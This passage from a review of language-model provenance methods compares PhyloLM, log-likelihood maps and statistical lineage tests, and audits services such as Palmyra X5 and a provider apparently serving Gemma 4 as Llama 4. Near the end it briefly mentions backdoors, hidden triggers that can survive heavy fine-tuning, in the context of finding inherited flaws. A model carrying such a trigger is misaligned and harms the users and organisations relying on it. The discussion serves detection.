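The estimate of 70 tokens per question is probably too low for the leaderboard's version of MMLU, which put five worked examples before each question. If that makes each query six times as long, the same number of tokens covers only about 195 questions, and the standard error rises to 3.6 points. That is still about half of PhyloLM's error. For a single benchmark, testing a model on a random sample of the questions is therefore a better use of tokens. PhyloLM makes more sense for rough estimates on many benchmarks, because one set of queries serves them all, provided the reference models already have scores.

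### The log-likelihood model map

Another way to compare models is to measure the probability each assigns to the same texts. Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector*, did this for 1,018 open models. They took 10,000 passages of at most 1,024 bytes from the Pile. For every passage *x*, they added up the logarithms of the probabilities that model *i* gave to each successive token in the passage. The total, $\ell_i(x)$, is the log-likelihood of the passage, and the 10,000 totals are the model's coordinates on a map.

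Some models give higher probabilities to nearly all text, so the method first subtracts each model's average log-likelihood, $\bar\ell_i$. The distance then depends on which passages each model makes unusually probable. With *M* passages, it has a direct statistical meaning:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{s=1}^{M}\left[\left(\ell_i(x_s)-\bar\ell_i\right)-\left(\ell_j(x_s)-\bar\ell_j\right)\right]^2\approx 2\,\mathrm{KL}(p_i,p_j).$$

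KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The approximation assumes that both models already approximate the source of the passages well.

This method avoids two weaknesses of PhyloLM. It computes the probabilities directly, so there is no error from having only 32 samples. And because the log-likelihood covers the whole passage, models with different tokenizers can be compared without a rule about the first four characters. But the method needs the probability of every token in a given text, which usually means having the model's weights. PhyloLM works on more closed models because it needs only sampled text.

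The map also processes about 30 times as many tokens per model as PhyloLM. Its passages average 972 bytes, which comes to about 2.4 million tokens per model at a typical four bytes per token. Reading a token takes less compute than generating one, so the difference in compute is smaller. PhyloLM queries each model once and stores the results. Comparing 1,018 models would take about 518,000 pairwise calculations, but these are simple arithmetic and need no further queries. Oyama and colleagues' objection that methods based on generated text need too much compute at large scale, because they compare models pair by pair, is therefore weak when applied to PhyloLM.

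The map shows why output distances can predict ability across families. The ten nearest neighbours of CodeGemma 2B, Google's small programming model, are all programming models from other developers, and none is a Gemma model. They are useful for guessing CodeGemma's abilities but misleading about its ancestry.

Oyama and colleagues also used the coordinates to predict scores on the same six benchmarks from the same leaderboard, which ran from April 2023 to June 2024. Nearly all of their models have between 1 and 13 billion parameters, a much narrower range than in PhyloLM's experiment, so size should explain less of the variation in scores. Running PhyloLM on these models, leaving out the same families for both methods, would show how much accuracy PhyloLM loses by relying on samples.

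### Newer models

The models in PhyloLM's prediction experiment date from the first half of 2024 or earlier. The public tool from Yax and colleagues does not predict scores for the newer models that visitors add. In a new test, some models would score higher than any in the original training set, and the regression has no examples in that range. Many newer models also write out long reasoning before they answer. Their scores depend on the quality of that reasoning, which may be hard to judge from the first four characters of a continuation.

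## Closed models and the tracing of provenance

A method that needs only outputs is most useful for closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Yax and colleagues ran PhyloLM on 45 closed models. Fourteen are the OpenAI completion models in the large tree, and most of the rest are chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. The table lists the main patterns and the explanations Yax and colleagues suggest.

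| Models | Pattern | Suggested explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Versions from November 2023 onward resemble each other and differ sharply from earlier ones | A major change in training |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Claude 3 stands apart from Claude 2 and, on the code genes, is close to Google's models | A change in training, with similar code data or text generated by another model |
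| PaLM and Gemini (Google) | They share a branch | Shared training data |
| Mistral's closed models | Most resemble the newest GPT-4 versions, but one from December 2023 resembles the older ones | Similar data or text generated by another model |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct (OpenAI) | Its nearest neighbour is davinci-002, another OpenAI model | davinci-002 may be its parent |

These explanations are conjectures. Yax and colleagues had no ground truth to check them against, and they write that for the chat models they had to "completely guess" the reasons.

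The last row is weak evidence of descent, because OpenAI may never have released the true base of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The math tree also places gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and davinci-002 near CausalLM, a fine-tuned version of Qwen, although these OpenAI models have no documented link to Qwen.

The November 2023 split may also come from a change in how the models begin their replies. Sample alleles from the March 2023 version of GPT-4 include "I'm", "You'" and "To s", which look like the openings of replies to a user. For chat models, the first four characters may mostly reflect this opening style, which a developer can change without changing much else.

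### The interface problem

A chat service puts markers around the user's text and sometimes adds instructions that the user cannot see. The model continues all of this text, so the same fragment becomes a different gene on each service.

Yax and colleagues tested the effect of the interface with Mistral 7B, which they could query through a chat interface or with plain text. PhyloLM did not place the two versions near each other. The preprint lists them as the same model, but if the chat service ran an instruction-tuned version, fine-tuning would explain part of the gap. However, the tree of all the models suggests that the interface matters, because the chat models share one branch regardless of who made them. Yax and colleagues propose sending text to every model in a chat format, but they note that models learn different chat markers during fine-tuning, which could introduce a new bias.

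A model can receive hidden text along with a user's question. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) sent the same one-line question to many models through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to model providers. GPT-4o's bill listed 12 input tokens, while the bill for xAI's Grok 4.7 listed 1,247. Different tokenizers cannot explain a gap that large, so either xAI or OpenRouter was adding a long prefix. Parikh also found that putting a one-line instruction before the question reduced the accuracy of identifying models from their answers by 6 to 16 percentage points.

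Sampling settings cause a similar problem. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DISTDNA*, compared 41 models by the meaning of their whole answers. On a distance scale from 0 to 1, a model at temperature 0.8 was 0.975 from the same model at temperature 1, farther than the average of 0.943 between two models from the same family. They also used four-character frequencies, in the style of PhyloLM, to identify the right model out of 115 under varying settings. Choosing the nearest reference gave an F1 score of 0.58 (1 is perfect), against 0.81 for their own method. Identifying the exact model is harder than finding its family, so this result understates PhyloLM's performance at its usual task.

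### From a distance to a test

Some model will always be nearest to the suspect, related or not, so an investigator should name both the suspect and a proposed parent before looking at the distances. The investigator then needs controls, models known to be unrelated to the suspect but similar to the proposed parent in ability and purpose, to show how much agreement to expect without inheritance. The investigator must also set the threshold for calling two models related in advance, and estimate its error rate from other pairs whose relationship is known.

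Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, built a test along these lines. They send *T* random short prompts to the suspect *g* and the proposed parent *f*, and record the most likely next token from each. The agreement between the two models is

$$\mu=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_j)=g(x_j)\right],$$

the share of prompts on which the tokens match. This is very close to PhyloLM's similarity. If each model always gives the same continuation of a gene, S is also the share of genes on which two models match, so μ is S at temperature 0, with one token in place of four characters.

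Nikolić and colleagues add a comparison with controls. They measure the suspect's agreement with each control in the same way, and use a z-test to check whether its agreement with the parent is higher by more than chance. Suppose the suspect agrees with the parent on 50% of prompts and with a control on 45%. With 500 prompts, *z* is about 1.6 and the p-value about 0.06, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. With 3,000 prompts, *z* is about 3.9 and the p-value about 0.00005.

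The parent has to beat every control. With *m* controls, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/*m*, the next at most 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. This procedure, the Holm-Bonferroni method, keeps the chance of any false rejection across all comparisons at 5% or less.

Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, in two sets: models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and models with fewer than 1 billion. In the main experiment, the program itself selected the most similar pre-trained model as the candidate parent and tested it against all the others, which served as controls. Precision is the share of the test's positive results that are correct, and recall is the share of derived models that it identifies.

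| Prompts | Precision, larger models | Recall, larger models | Precision, smaller models | Recall, smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 2,000 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

With 3,000 prompts, they report precision of 90–95% and recall of 80–90%. Naming a candidate parent in advance raised precision to nearly 100% and left recall about the same.

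Precision falls as the number of prompts grows because the 5% significance level accounts only for chance in which prompts were sampled. Two unrelated models may agree slightly more than usual because they learned from similar data. That agreement is real, and more prompts make it easier to detect, so the test becomes more likely to flag the models as related. The rate of false accusations must therefore be measured in trials on models whose ancestry is known, since the significance level does not give it.

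The choice of controls matters just as much. With four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones, which include specialised medical and coding models. A coding model will agree more with any other coding model than with four general-purpose ones. An investigator can avoid much of this error by choosing controls from the same field.

Nikolić and colleagues also reduced the number of prompts needed. For each prompt, they drew 64 candidates and kept the one on which the known models disagreed most. About 500 such prompts did as well as 3,000 random ones, although the formal guarantee no longer holds. PhyloLM picks its genes at random and might benefit from the same selection.

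The test requires query access to the suspect model, the proposed parent and the controls, but no weights or training data. PhyloLM could supply the similarity score for such a test, and Yax and colleagues' table of similarities includes many models that could serve as controls.

### Training order and shared mistakes

Controls reduce the problem of shared data but cannot remove it, because the suspect and the proposed parent may share training texts that the controls lack. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using the order of the training data. Language models assign slightly higher probability to texts from late in their training. If the parent's developer shuffled the texts randomly, an independently trained model would favour those from late in the parent's training only by chance, even if it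 was trained on the same collection.

The test takes a sample of the parent model's training texts, measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each one, and correlates these probabilities with the texts' positions in the training order. Because the order was random, the p-value is exact. Some texts are easy for every model to predict, so subtracting an unrelated reference model's probabilities removes some of the noise and cuts the number of queries about tenfold.

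Kuditipudi and colleagues tested over 40 models fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo, two families with published training data. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases, so an independent model would produce a correlation this strong at most once in 100 million tests. The three weakest results came from small models that had become much worse than their base at predicting ordinary text. The test also revealed an apparent error in Pythia's documentation. One 2.8-billion-parameter model was listed as trained on a version of the Pile without duplicates, but it matched the order of the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

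This test gives the strongest evidence of the three, but it needs the most access. The correlations are small, between 0.001 and 0.1, so the experiments used 100,000 tokens of queries for each Pythia model and 5 million for each OLMo model. The tester also needs the training order, which few developers publish. A developer can run the test on its own records. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that the developer could let outsiders verify the result by disclosing the order of one part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

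Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, look for shared mistakes, because capable models share correct answers even when they are unrelated. They give the source model multiple-choice questions from MMLU and keep 40 that it answers wrongly with high confidence, regardless of the order of the options. They prefer questions on which an unrelated model does not make the same mistake. The suspect model then answers these questions with the options in four different orders, and its score is the share of its answers that repeat the source's mistakes.

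The tester needs token probabilities from the source model but only text from the suspect. On 770 pairs from 56 models, Stemma had an AUC of 0.967 and detected 87.8% of related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1%. "Related" means belonging to the same family of derived models, so a high score does not show which model came first.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how the chat interface affects other tests. The table gives AUCs for Stemma and for a continuous score based on Nikolić and colleagues' test. The first row uses base models as sources, the second uses instruction-tuned models, and the third uses both.

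| Prompt format | Nikolić and colleagues | Stemma |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text for the source, often chat for the suspect | 0.461 | 0.964 |
| Chat for the source | 0.722 | 0.970 |
| Plain text for both | 0.988 | 0.965 |

Next-token agreement works very well when both models receive plain text and fails completely when the formats differ. PhyloLM was not in the comparison, but the Mistral 7B check suggests that it has the same weakness. A model's choice of an option is much less affected by a change of format than the first few characters of its reply.

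Zhang and colleagues took the 1% false-positive rate from the same pairs they used for the evaluation, so a threshold fixed in advance might do worse. Even 1% is high for a search across many models. If one suspect in 100 comes from the source, the test will flag an average of 0.88 related models and 0.99 unrelated ones for every 100 tested, so more than half of the models it flags will be unrelated.

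Error rates also vary between benchmarks. In *SetPrint*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) compared several methods, but not Stemma, on 149 model instances. Their own method detected 40% of derived models at a false-positive rate of 1%. *LLM DNA* with a classifier detected 29% and had an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.979 in its own evaluation.

All these tests assume that nobody is disguising the model.

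### Palmyra X5 and other cases

Writer, an American company, sells Palmyra X5 as its own model and has not named a base model for it. Parikh compared it with 93 other models by asking each one 96 questions with one-word answers, such as "Name a bird", and counting how often it gave each answer. Forty answers are enough to identify the exact model among the 94 in 92.5% of trials. Palmyra X5 and Qwen3 235B, an open model from Alibaba, were each other's nearest neighbours. Qwen3 235B matched Palmyra X5 better than the next candidate did by 2.3 nats per question, so Palmyra's typical answer was about ten times as probable under Qwen3's profile as under the runner-up's.

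Parikh says this shows that the two models answer alike but does not prove that one derives from the other. Both could have learned from the same generated text, and Palmyra X5's bills suggest that hidden instructions may affect its answers. Writer reports that X5's successor, Palmyra x6, is based on another developer's model, GLM-5.2, which makes a similar origin for X5 more plausible but does not confirm it. A test like Stemma looks feasible, since Qwen3's weights are public and Palmyra X5 can be queried.

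Parikh's audit of 96 services offering open models shows that a nearest neighbour can be misleading. One service sold Kimi K2.5, but its answers matched the older Kimi K2. When Parikh turned off step-by-step reasoning at other providers of K2.5, all three that returned usable answers also matched K2, so the reasoning setting alone could explain the first service's mismatch.

Another service claimed to offer Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, but its answers matched Google's Gemma 4. Two of three replies also gave the model's name as Gemma 4, and the token counts billed for three test messages were exactly Gemma 4's. The provider replied that it was running Meta's model and did not address the counts. The agreement of these three kinds of evidence makes the case much stronger than a distance alone would.

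Token counts worked well as supporting evidence in that case, but they fail as a general test of family. Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, sent 30 texts to pairs of models and compared the billed input token counts. If two models share a tokenizer and a chat format, the counts should differ by the same amount for every text. Chen scored each pair by the share of texts with the most common difference. Among 12 development pairs, those from the same named family all scored at least 0.789 and the others at most 0.533, so a threshold of 0.725 separated the two groups.

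Chen then froze the threshold and tried 12 new pairs. Six produced no valid score, mainly because services limited the requests or left out the token counts. Among the other six, the test correctly classified both unrelated pairs but only two of the four related ones. It missed the pair of Qwen 3.8 models and the pair of DeepSeek V4 models. With only four related pairs, the detection rate is very uncertain (95% interval 15% to 85%), but the test did not repeat its perfect result on the development pairs. Yax and colleagues' preprint reports no comparable trial of PhyloLM with a frozen threshold.

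### Uses of provenance

Developers want to know whether others comply with their licences. Meta's Llama 3 licence, for example, requires products that use the model to display "Built with Meta Llama 3". A company might fine-tune such a model and claim to have trained its own from scratch. A PhyloLM distance can suggest which base model to test, but a false accusation is harmful, so the developer needs a formal test before acting. If the developer kept a record of the order of its training data, Kuditipudi and colleagues' method can provide evidence close to proof. Zhang and colleagues advise against using their score as the sole basis for attribution, and Hu and colleagues call for corroborating evidence and an appeal process.

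When someone discovers a flaw in a base model, such as a bias or a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave), an organisation has to find which of its models inherited it. A small PhyloLM distance is enough evidence for deciding which models to inspect first, because a false alarm leads only to an extra inspection. But a large distance does not show that a model is free of the flaw, because heavy fine-tuning can change most of a model's outputs and leave a backdoor in place.

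Undisclosed distillation is the hardest kind of provenance to trace. Yax and colleagues suggest that model-generated training data could explain why Claude 3 resembles Google's models on the code genes, but similar human-written code would explain it equally well, so the distance is at most weak evidence of distillation. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested fine-tuned models and averages of fine-tuned models, so their results do not show whether training order would reveal distillation. Records of the training data, or of large-scale queries to the suspected teacher, would be more direct evidence.

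Buyers may want to know what a product is built on before they accept its licence terms or security risks. They can usually reach the model only through the vendor's interface, where PhyloLM is least reliable. With a match like the one between Palmyra X5 and Qwen3, they can still ask the vendor about a specific base model and request documentation or a contractual statement of the product's origin.
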